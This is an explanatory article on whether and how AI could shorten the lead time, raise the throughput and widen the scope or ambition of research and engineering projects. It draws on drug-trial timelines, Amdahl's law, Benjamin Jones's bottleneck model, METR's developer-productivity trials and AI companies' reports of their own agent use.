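# How AI-driven acceleration of research might change the pace and ambition of technical and engineering projects

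## What sets the pace of a technical project

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of the work of research and engineering, including writing software, analysing data, searching the scientific literature, proving theorems and proposing designs for molecules and materials. But developing a new drug or building a power station takes much more than reasoning. Economists disagree about how much AI's faster reasoning could speed up technical projects, how much larger or more ambitious it could make them, and how soon either change would show.

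Much of the newest work comes from agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, using tools such as a code editor. The economics blog Noahpinion describes a case from 2026 in which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divided the analysis of a mouse-brain gene atlas among thousands of agents. Each agent took one disrupted gene, studied how the brain's cells responded, searched the literature and proposed an explanation. OpenAI's researchers estimated that people working one gene at a time would have needed months to a year. The agents produced leads that still need testing in the laboratory. General-purpose models have also settled well-known open problems in mathematics. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) mentions a paper written entirely by AI that received review scores high enough for acceptance at a machine-learning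 workshop. Progress on open-ended conceptual research seems slower, a point Noahpinion also makes despite its optimism.

### From idea to operation

A new medicine passes through the same stages as most technologies. These stages overlap in practice, and a late failure can force a team to start over.

| Stage | In the case of a medicine | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Choosing a disease and a protein to act on | Mostly thinking |
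| Experiment | Laboratory tests of what the protein does | Physical work, with analysis in between |
| Design | Choosing a molecule that should act on the protein | Mostly thinking and computing |
| Prototype | Making the molecule and trying it in animals, then in people | Physical work and a great deal of waiting |
| Approval | A regulator's review of the evidence | Reading, then waiting |
| Construction | Fitting out a plant to make the drug in quantity | Mostly physical work |
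| Use | Doctors prescribe the drug and watch for side effects | Training, habit and waiting |

Human trials take up most of the years in drug development. They have three phases: a small test of safety, a larger test for signs of benefit, and a large comparison with existing treatment or no treatment. According to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, a successful drug in the period 2011–2020 spent on average 2.3 years in phase I, 3.6 in phase II, 3.3 in phase III and 1.3 with the regulator, a total of about 10.5 years. Estimates vary with the method. The same article cites a median of about 8.3 years from *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022), which used review documents from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). These figures exclude discovery and laboratory work. *Trends in clinical development timeframes for antiviral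 drugs launched in the UK* cites a review that put the time from research finding to medical practice at 17 years, though definitions of the start and end points vary widely.

Doctors and statisticians think hard about a clinical trial before it starts and after it finishes, but how long it runs depends on how quickly patients enrol and how long the disease takes to respond. Other technologies divide their time differently. Software needs almost no construction and often no approval, while much of the early time on a power station project goes to permits and construction.

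Speeding up one stage may therefore do little to shorten the total time. Medical Xpress' *New drug development still takes 8 years despite faster FDA review* (2009), citing figures from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, reports that the FDA had cut its average review to 1.1 years by 2005–07. But trials had grown longer, so trials and review together still took about eight years. A bottleneck is a necessary step that has not sped up and so limits the speed of the whole project.

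### Lead time, throughput, scope and ambition

"Faster" can mean a shorter lead time or a higher throughput. Lead time is the calendar time from the start of a project to a working result, such as the ten and a half years above if the project is counted as starting at the first human trial. Throughput is the number of projects or results completed per year, such as the 50 novel drugs the FDA's drug centre approved in 2024 (Craven, 2025, *CDER approved 50 novel drugs in 2024, record number of biosimilars*).

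Over a long steady run, a simple identity connects them:

throughput = projects under way ÷ average lead time

Suppose a laboratory runs six projects at a time and each takes three years, so it finishes two a year. If software halved the staff's desk work, the same people could run twelve projects. But if each project still had to wait three years for cell cultures, patients or machine time, the laboratory would finish four a year and no project would finish sooner. Someone waiting for a particular cure would wait just as long, though the odds of some cure arriving each year would improve.

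Something like this has happened in medicine, where annual drug approvals rose by more than half while trials got slightly longer. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a Tufts count of 377 medicines, in which average trial time rose from 83.1 months for those approved in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months for those approved in the next five years. Craven gives an average of 47 novel drugs a year for the decade to 2024, and the FDA gives 38 a year since 2007, which together imply fewer than 30 a year before 2015.

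A project's size can also mean two things, its scope or its ambition. Scope is how much work the project involves, measured by its analyses, parts, tests and people. A trial with 5,000 patients in ten countries has a wider scope than one with 50 patients in a single hospital. Ambition is how far the project's goal goes beyond what has already been done, and therefore how likely the project is to fail. Developing the first drug for a disease with no treatment is more ambitious than developing the fifth drug for high blood pressure.

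The fifth drug for a disease may well need a bigger trial than the first, because its makers have to show an advantage over treatments that already work, and a small advantage takes many patients to detect. Scope can therefore grow while ambition shrinks. A first treatment for a rare disease can be more ambitious but have a smaller trial, since there are few patients to enrol. Added scope can also use up the time saved by faster work. A team that saves six months on analysis may spend them on another round of tests, leaving its lead time unchanged.

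### Is each step harder than the last?

AI enters research at a time when, by one widely used measure, progress has been getting more expensive. Nicholas Bloom, Charles I. Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, report that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Their method rests on an accounting identity:

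growth rate of a technology = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity here means progress per unit of research effort. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years (Moore's law), or grown by roughly 35% a year. Because this growth rate has been steady, any rise in the number of researchers implies a proportional fall in what each one achieves.

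The figure of 18 is based on research spending. In the 2017 working-paper version, the four economists start with what 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers spent on research between 1971 and 2014, using patent records to separate out the chip research of conglomerates such as IBM. They divide that spending by the average income of college-educated men in the United States to get a number of "effective researchers", the people the budget could have hired if it had all gone on wages. The spending includes machines and materials, so the number is not a headcount. By this measure, research productivity in chips fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. Other ways of counting the industry's spending give a fall of between 8-fold and 26-fold.

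"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports falling research productivity for crop yields as well as chips, with a decline of about 5% a year for crop yields. For the US economy as a whole, the paper measures progress by the growth of total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. That growth has slowed somewhat since the 1930s while research effort has risen 23-fold, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

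Critics have mostly objected to measuring progress in percentages, not to the figures themselves. Clancy, in a review also called *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives the example of corn. Between 1980 and 2008, a roughly constant research effort added about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. Yields rose from about 100 bushels to about 150, so the same yearly gain shrank from 1.5% to 1.0%. Research productivity therefore fell when measured in percentages but not in bushels. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes the same objection to the chip figures, noting that after some 25 doublings, the next one adds tens of millions of times as much density as the first did, so it unsurprisingly takes more people. Growth economists use percentages because steady percentage growth in incomes requires steady percentage growth in technology. But "harder to find" then means "harder to keep growing exponentially",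 as Bloom and his co-authors themselves acknowledge.

Another objection is that any single technology eventually runs out of room for improvement, and that progress comes from moving to new ones, as from horses to cars. Chip density is a narrow measure, since it doesn't capture engineers' work on energy efficiency. Total factor productivity, the economy-wide measure, partly answers this objection because it includes gains from new kinds of product, but it can also slow for reasons unrelated to research.

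The most serious recent challenge concerns that weakness. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed US firms' patents over 45 years and found that average patents per unit of research spending had increased. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a magazine account of an earlier version, puts the rise at 50% since 1977, with a tripling for "breakthrough" patents, those whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. The data are too noisy to establish that the overall ratio rose, but they show no collapse. Firms' average growth did decline after adjusting for patenting, which Asterisk attributes to markets in which less productive firms keep their customers. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, likewise find that research in US manufacturing has become more effective, and conclude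 that its results become obsolete sooner as rivals overtake them.

A patent certifies that an idea is new but doesn't show how far it advances a technology. Patents per dollar can therefore rise while density gains per dollar fall, and both camps may have measured correctly. If good ideas have become scarce relative to effort, the economy needs the inexpensive research effort that AI could provide, but if the trouble lies in getting ideas adopted, the same obstacle will hold up much of the extra research.

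Part of the decline may also come from a change in who does research. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that the ablest people went into research first and that expansion brought in others less suited to it. They estimate that this lowered average ability by 37% to 53%. Halving average ability would account for a factor of two, which matters but is far short of 41.

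Clancy concludes that there is more agreement in this debate than there appears to be. With few exceptions, constant proportional progress has required ever more research effort, and technology kept advancing because societies supplied that effort.

### The burden of knowledge

One explanation for the rising cost is that researchers have more to learn. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, Benjamin F. Jones (2008) argues that as discoveries accumulate, each generation has to learn more to reach the frontier of a field. People can respond by studying longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or by specializing more narrowly, which forces them to work with others. His example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but they needed Federico Faggin because neither of them knew how to turn their architecture into a working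 chip.

Benjamin Jones tested the idea on US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors working alone became less likely to switch technical fields from one patent to the next, which he interprets as a rise in specialisation of about 6% a decade. The age at first invention rose by 0.66 years a decade, though he could find birth dates for only a minority of inventors. Patents that built on more earlier work also had larger teams. Drug patents, for example, averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices.

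Surprisingly, inventors in almost every field were about 29 at their first invention. Benjamin Jones's model explains this through career choice. If a field with more to learn required much longer training for the same reward, newcomers would choose other fields. People in such fields therefore train for about as long as anyone else but specialize more narrowly.

Specialists find it hard to move to new topics. In a 2026 talk, *AI in Research & Development*, Benjamin Jones describes a "pivot penalty" that Hill and colleagues measured in papers and patents. The further researchers stray from their previous work, the less impact the new work tends to have. This penalty was steeper in the 2010s than in the 1970s. A project therefore needs more people who each understand a part, and more time to fit the parts together.

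AI might ease both problems. Keeping chip density rising at its old rate took nearly 7% more research effort each year, and the supply of trained people cannot grow that fast indefinitely. Noahpinion argues that AI agents remove this limit, because data centres can add "researchers" without decades of schooling and without drawing on less able recruits. A model trained on the literature of every field can also combine methods that no single specialist knows, which might ease the burden of knowledge. Castellacci and colleagues suggest that smaller teams could then take on work that used to need large collaborations.

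A small team that uses a language model to work in unfamiliar fields may still need a specialist to check the results because, as Benjamin Jones points out, the model's mistakes are hardest to catch when they fall outside the user's expertise. He also doubts that better ideas alone will bring a tenfold acceleration. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins at a scale and cost that no laboratory could match, but knowing a protein's shape is an early step towards a drug, and the later experiments still have to be done.

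## How faster research tasks turn into faster progress

AlphaFold's limited effect on drug research is an example of an older problem. In the 1960s, computer engineers asked how much faster a program would run if only part of it could use extra processors. The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave an answer in 1967, and researchers now apply it to AI and whole projects.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a fraction f of the work runs S times faster and the rest takes as long as before. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes 1 − f for the unchanged part plus f/S for the faster part, so

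speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, gives the example of AI doing 40% of the work 90 times faster. In a ten-year project, four years of work would shrink to about 16 days, but the other six years would remain, so the project would run about 1.65 times as fast. Infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 1.67, because the speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of the work that AI speeds up. Extending the 90-fold gain from 40% to 50% of the work would help far more, raising the speedup to 1.98.

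Fields differ in how much of their work AI can speed up. Duraisamy, who studies turbulence, sorts research bottlenecks into five groups: deep insight, routine labour such as cleaning data, experiments, infrastructure and capital, and verification, which includes safety certification. AI mainly helps with insight and routine labour, and with parts of experiments and verification. In pure mathematics, the work AI helps with might make up 90% of the bottleneck, which would allow a tenfold speedup. In commercial aviation it might make up 30%, which would allow a speedup of about 1.4 times, because companies still have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, convince regulators and replace fleets. Drugs and materials fall in between, because AI can speed up design far more than testing.

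These percentages are guesses, as Duraisamy says, but the conclusion about aviation doesn't depend much on the exact figure. If AI could accelerate half of the work instead of 30%, the maximum overall speedup would still be only twofold. A tenfold speedup would require it to accelerate 90%.

The formula assumes that the steps happen in sequence. When they overlap, the critical path (the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence) matters more than the total amount of work. The formula also assumes that a laboratory does nothing with the money and people that faster work frees up.

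### A model of research tasks

A laboratory with cheaper analysis could spend the savings on the tasks that limit its progress. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones includes this shift in spending in a model of how much progress a fixed research budget can buy. The goal can be narrow, such as finding the structure of one protein, or broad, such as longer life.

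The model divides research into many tasks and combines their outputs into a rate of progress:

rate of progress = ζ × Z^φ × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

Z is the outcome researchers want to improve, such as survival with a particular cancer, and r is the output at a single task. The constant ζ converts research into progress. The exponent φ describes whether each advance makes the next one easier (φ above zero) or harder (φ below zero). In the long run φ matters, but it does not affect the results below, because they compare speeds from the same starting point. The bottleneck parameter θ describes how much a weak task holds back the rest.

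Either machines or people perform each task:

output of a machine task: r = m × x

output of a human task: r = H × l

Here x is the amount of machinery a laboratory uses on the task, and m is the machinery's productivity. The amount of labour is l, and H is a researcher's productivity, which Benjamin Jones assumes is the same for every task. The automation share, γ, is the fraction of tasks that machines do, where "machines" include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. People could in principle do every task, so a laboratory uses machines only for tasks where they produce more per dollar than people do.

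Machinery costs μ per unit and researchers earn a wage w. One unit of output therefore costs μ/m from a machine and w/H from a person. Let M be the average productivity of machines across their tasks, with extra weight on the tasks they do badly. If the laboratory divides its budget D in the best possible way, then

rate of progress = ζ × Z^φ × D ÷ [γ(μ/M)^b + (1 − γ)(w/H)^b]^(1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

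Everything after the division sign is the cost of one unit of research. If that cost halves, the same budget buys twice the progress.

### The bottleneck parameter

θ determines what kind of average the model takes. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, and output is 1 on the first and 100 on the second.

| θ | Kind of average | Average of 1 and 100 | Elasticity of substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
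| 1 | Arithmetic (the ordinary average) | 50.5 | Infinite |
| 0 | Geometric | 10 | 1 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 1.98 | 0.5 |
| Minus infinity | The smallest value | 1 | 0 |

Excellence at one task makes up for weakness at another in an ordinary average, but hardly does in a harmonic average. If output at one of two tasks stays at 1, their harmonic average can rise only to 2, even if output at the other becomes infinite. In his 2026 talk, Benjamin Jones compared research to a rocket with a thousand parts, which will not fly without its engine however good the other parts are. He also contrasted research with school exams, which average a student's marks. A student who scores 98% has done very well, but in research the missing 2% can make a project fail.

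Amdahl's law is the case θ = −1, because the speed of a whole job is the harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts, weighted by the amount of work in each.

Economists usually describe the same property with the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − θ). It measures how far users shift towards an input when it becomes cheaper. At θ = −1 the elasticity is 0.5. If machine work became 100 times cheaper relative to human work, a laboratory would use only 10 times as much of it per unit of human work, because more analysis is of little use without more experiments to analyse. Machines' share of the budget would therefore fall.

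### What smarter machines can buy

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in 2024 that people discuss the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra progress comes from extra intelligence. Benjamin Jones uses his model to quantify these returns.

In his main example, θ is −1, machines do half of all tasks, and they account for a third of research spending. These figures imply that machines are four times as cost-effective as people at the tasks they do. Suppose, then, that a unit of task output costs $1 from a machine and $4 from a person. At θ = −1 the cost formula averages the square roots of these costs and squares the result:

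(½ × √1 + ½ × √4)² = 1.5² = 2.25

If machines became infinitely good at their present tasks, their output would cost nothing. The first term would disappear, and the cost of a unit of research would fall from $2.25 to (½ × √4)² = $1. The same budget would then buy 2.25 times as much progress, the most that improvement at those tasks alone could achieve.

Most of this gain comes from early improvements in the machines. Machines that are twice as good multiply the rate of progress by 1.23, machines ten times as good by 1.68, and machines a hundred times as good by 2.04. For small improvements, the percentage gain in the rate of progress equals the percentage gain in machine productivity times the machines' share of spending. Making machines 1% better speeds up progress by a third of 1% at first, but by less as machines improve and their share of spending falls.

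However, AI cannot replace every machine. Laboratories also pay for particle accelerators, telescopes, electricity and buildings. If AI does only half of the present machine tasks, the other half still cost $1. Infinitely good AI then lowers the cost of a unit of research to (¼ × √1 + ½ × √4)², or about $1.56, which speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.44.

### Why breadth matters more than brilliance

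AI can also take over tasks that people do now. If it takes over a quarter of them, people perform 37.5% of all tasks instead of 50%. If machines are also infinitely good at everything they do, the cost of a unit of research falls to (0.375 × √4)², or about $0.56, and progress can speed up at most 4 times. If AI takes over 90% of human tasks instead of a quarter, the cost falls to one cent and the maximum speedup rises to 225 times.

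Benjamin Jones treats a tenfold speedup as the mark of transformative AI, because the Industrial Revolution raised economic growth by a factor of roughly 10 to 20. In his example, AI can't produce that speedup until it takes over 53% of human tasks. At 60%, machines would have to become roughly 100 times as productive as they are now. At 80%, 10 times would be enough, and if AI took over all human tasks, less than five times would be enough.

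Making AI better at tasks it already does lowers only the cost of those tasks, so it matters less than expanding the range of tasks AI can do. In the example, the tasks AI already does account for a third of spending, so even if AI did them for free, the other two thirds would remain. Each additional task that AI takes over from people removes some of that remaining cost.

Automating more tasks also has limits on its own. If machines took over every human task but became no better than they are at their present tasks, progress would speed up by 2.25 times. If they were only barely cheaper than people, automating everything would bring almost no gain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a related model of AI research, separates the same two effects, using one number for how much research AI can produce per unit of computing power as technology advances and another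 for how quickly the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks.

Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a brilliant AI thinking at 10 to 100 times human speed. Benjamin Jones replies that if θ is −1 and more than half of human research tasks cannot be done on a computer, even these AIs would not produce a tenfold acceleration. Amodei also expects factors other than intelligence to limit progress, but he forecasts a century of biological progress in five to ten years, a speedup of at least tenfold. He must therefore expect AI to be able to do much of the work, or the bottlenecks to be weaker than in Jones's example.

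### How strong are the bottlenecks?

These results all depend heavily on θ. The table below gives the ceilings for other values of θ, using the same formula and again with machines at one third of spending. The last column shows the extreme case, where the weakest task alone determines progress.

| Tasks at which machines become infinitely good | θ = −½ | θ = −1 | θ = minus infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
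| Half of present machine tasks | 1.7 times | 1.44 times | 1.2 times |
| All present machine tasks | 3.4 times | 2.25 times | 1.5 times |
| These plus 25% of human tasks | 8 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| These plus 50% of human tasks | 27 times | 9 times | 3 times |
| These plus 90% of human tasks | 3,375 times | 225 times | 15 times |
| Human tasks AI must take over for a tenfold speedup | 30% | 53% | 85% |

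Benjamin Jones takes his value of −1 for θ from a study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor in 2019. They examined how the results of research teams depend on their members in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median one, which is evidence that weak contributions hold research back. Applying the figure to AI is an assumption, because the study concerns the mix of people in a team, and a weak co-author may hold back a paper more or less than a slow experiment holds back an AI-assisted project.

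Benjamin Jones takes the experience of his own profession, economics, as a sign that θ is low. Inverting the matrix for one large statistical regression by hand would take a lifetime, and a computer does it in a minute, but economists' understanding of the economy has not accelerated in anything like the same proportion. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because regression may have been a small part of the work. With θ = 0, a ten-billion-fold improvement in tasks that took 5% of spending would speed up progress only about threefold, and a speedup of that size might be hard to notice if it were spread over several decades.

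*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes a weaker bottleneck. It gives thinking a weight of 70% in research and physical inputs 30%, and combines them with an elasticity of 1 (θ = 0). A hundredfold increase in thinking then multiplies research effort by about 25, before accounting for duplicated work, and more thinking can keep raising research effort without limit. With the same weights and θ = −1, a hundredfold increase in thinking would multiply progress by about 7, and an infinite increase by about 11.

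Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity for AI research, which measures how easily researchers' thinking can replace computing power for experiments. In their baseline model the two were strong substitutes, so extra thinking could make up for scarce computing power. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AI models, the elasticity fell to about zero, the extreme case in the table. The estimated strength of the computing bottleneck therefore depends on how the economic model represents experiments. The study's data on computing power and wages were also limited.

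### What the spending shares leave out

The starting figure of one third comes from US and international statistics, in which labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites US data in which labour's share is about 70%, and points out that AI could do some of the work now counted under other expenses. Benjamin Jones worries instead that much of the non-labour third pays for buildings and materials that AI cannot replace. In a published comment on his paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall (2025) examines how these shares are measured and what that implies for the model.

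The question matters most for the largest speedups. The 225-fold ceiling assumes that telescopes, chemicals and buildings become infinitely productive along with AI. If half of today's machine tasks stay as they are, AI that takes over 90% of human tasks speeds up progress at most 18-fold. A tenfold speedup then requires AI to take over about 78% of human tasks instead of 53%.

The model also assumes that the laboratory can move money freely to the tasks that remain, which is why its first result is 2.25, while Amdahl's law with f equal to one third allows only 1.5. Free machine work gives a factor of 1.5, as in Amdahl's law. The laboratory then spends the saved third of its budget on more human work, which gives another factor of 1.5, and 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

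The ceiling of 225 is likewise 15 × 15. The second factor of 15 requires the laboratory to put fifteen times as much human effort into the last tenth of human tasks. Researchers whose old tasks AI had taken over could supply much of this effort if they could switch. But the pivot penalty makes switching harder, and the remaining tasks may need skills that few people have. If no one could switch and the laboratory could not hire, the ceiling would be 15, and AI would have to take over 85% of human tasks to produce a tenfold speedup.

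The model gives progress per dollar, which is closer to throughput than to lead time. A laboratory that saves money on analysis can pay for a second clinical trial, but neither trial ends sooner. Amdahl's law applied to time is a better guide to when a particular drug will arrive.

### When the tasks themselves change

Both formulas start from a fixed list of tasks, but new tools can add to it. Benjamin Jones cites Hall's comment that computers transformed important parts of particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the important work, and new tools may create new tasks for them.

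AI agents create such tasks too. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models the human effort that remains when an agent does a job. People must explain what they want wherever the agent cannot guess it, divide the job into pieces, check the results and correct mistakes. In one simulation, 30% of the decisions were new to the agent. With a fairly capable agent, people spent 0.84 units of effort per decision, where one unit is the effort of explaining one new decision. With a better agent, which made fewer mistakes and caught 80% of those it made, they spent 0.36. With either agent, doubling the size of the job roughly doubled the human effort.

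That last result follows from Liang's assumptions, including that a fixed share of decisions need a person. An agent that learned a user's wishes during the job could do better, and automatic tests can replace much of the checking in software. Checking matters because small error rates add up. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 100-step job succeeds only 37% of the time. A task that AI usually gets right may therefore still need a person, which keeps the automation share lower than scores on single tasks suggest.

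Liang also mentions Gustafson's law, a 1988 reply to Amdahl. Amdahl's law assumes the size of the job is fixed, but people with faster computers often take on bigger problems. A laboratory might likewise use AI to screen more molecules in the same time instead of finishing sooner, and its gain would be in scope or throughput.

AI can also make some tasks unnecessary. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Amodei's essay, one reader doubted that anyone could be confident that bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. AlphaFold lets researchers avoid one, since they can now use predicted structures for many proteins that once required months or years of laboratory work. Duraisamy accepts that robotic laboratories and "digital twins", detailed computer models of physical systems, could shorten other steps, and that crossing some threshold of intelligence could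 change the proportions altogether.

Removing a step has a large effect in Amdahl's law because it raises f. If simulation could replace half of the work that AI cannot now reach in Duraisamy's aviation example, f would rise from 30% to 65% and the ceiling on the speedup from 1.4 to 2.9 times. This is the best argument against treating today's ceilings as permanent. But replacing a step requires a method reliable enough for engineers and regulators to trust, and such methods often depend on years of earlier experiments. Duraisamy roughly estimates that the data that made AlphaFold possible took 100,000 years of doctoral research to produce.

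Benjamin Jones would settle these questions by measuring each field separately. He gives the example of PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI systems try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. It divides the work into 8,316 individually graded parts. The best system at the time could do 21% of the work, which gives an estimate of the automation share for this kind of research. To estimate θ, researchers would also need to vary the effort on separate tasks and observe how the final result changes.

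Most studies of AI assistance measure how much faster people complete a task. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) finds almost no evidence on how strongly research output responds to better AI, because these studies do not record improvements in AI in a form that economists can use. It also warns that research output tends to rise by less than the speedup on human tasks, since research requires more than human labour.

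## Measured speedups in software and AI research

Software is the easiest field in which to measure how much AI speeds up people's work. Programmers work through lists of separate tasks, so an experimenter can allow AI on some and forbid it on others. AI companies also publish figures on their own research, which is largely programming and produces models whose abilities outsiders can test.

### Trials with and without AI

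The early trials had conflicting results. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) timed 96 Google engineers on a complex task typical of their work. Three AI features cut the time by about 21%, though with a wide margin of error.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found the opposite a year later in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks in those projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. If the developers had chosen for themselves, they would have used AI on the tasks that suit it, making it impossible to separate the effect of AI from the effect of the task.

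When METR allowed developers to use AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and even afterward they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes similarly mistaken forecasts from outsiders, a 39% cut from economists and a 38% cut from machine-learning experts.

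The tools in that trial are long obsolete, so the slowdown is no guide to how today's agents affect speed. The participants' mistaken beliefs about whether AI sped them up still matter, because much of the later evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for returning developers (interval 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, and METR called the data an unreliable signal. Taken at face value, the two experiments suggest that AI slowed the original developers to 0.84 times their speed without it in early 2025 and raised the returning ones to 1.22 times by the end of the year.

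The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back certain tasks because METR might forbid AI on them, and one avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The experiment therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the speedup. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse.

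Timing the work had also become difficult. Developers who started an agent often worked on something unrelated while it ran, and then could not say how long the first task had taken. Some left tasks unfinished when METR assigned those tasks to the group without AI. Others produced work of different quality in the two conditions, such as by writing more tests or documentation in one.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), tries to estimate how much speedup the data might be missing. It puts the speedup at 6% across all developers, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. If half of the relevant tasks and developers were missing and resembled those that gained most, the overall figure would be about 20%. But nobody can recover the size of gains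 on tasks that developers never submitted, and a task that AI would have cut from 20 hours to two would be far outside this range.

METR has since tried a design that avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

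That is a large difference between two models, but it is not comparable with the earlier figures because it leaves out whatever Opus 4.6 already added to unaided work. The task also had a clear numerical target, which lets agents try one change after another without anyone having to judge the results. Such tasks suit AI well and are uncommon in research.

### Measurements inside AI companies

Trials of this kind cover hours of work by small groups. The main evidence about whole research organisations comes from the AI companies themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) counts "agent-workdays", each equal to eight hours of one agent's running time. Before June 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

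The news site Infobae, citing OpenAI's November update, reports that each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. For someone who works five days a week, that is about eight per human workday. Two thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times.

Success rates are more informative than counts of agent workdays, because an agent may spend a workday on a failed attempt or on something nobody would have paid a person to do. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that, between March and October, the share of tasks agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight.

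These averages cover research tasks with very different success rates. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

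People have to check an AI's results and redo its failures, so a 46% success rate does not mean they save 46% of their time. If a researcher can check the result of a three-hour task in half an hour, a 46% success rate brings the average time down to 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours, a speedup of 1.4 times. At 79%, the average is about 1.1 hours, a speedup of 2.7 times. At 25%, the researcher still spends 2.75 hours and gains hardly anything. This calculation assumes that failed attempts are worthless and that checking catches every failure, so the true speedup could be higher or lower.

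OpenAI cautions, according to Infobae, that part of the rise in agents' success rate may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If researchers learn what agents do well and delegate more of it, the success rate will rise even if the agents don't improve. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. It also found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

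Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help colleagues fix broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. TechRadar also reports that testing an experimental tool now takes one day instead of several. Waiting for a colleague's help can delay a whole project, so gains like these may shorten lead times by more than the hours of work saved.

Agents still make few of the decisions. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced in the first eight months of the year. OpenAI also asked researchers where the core ideas behind its recent models had come from. Those working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, although AI had helped implement them.

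Two months later, for GPT-6.2 Astra, the same group described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae reports that one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another came up with the main idea but said it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. One interviewee had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long, while others complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce work that needs close review.

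The share of Anthropic's research led by its model Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to an index the company published. Infobae explains that Claude "leads" a task when it can complete most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, and that no task in the index ran without any supervision. Even if Claude did this 26% instantly, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup from those tasks to 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35 times. Claude also helps with much of the remaining work, which could add to the gain.

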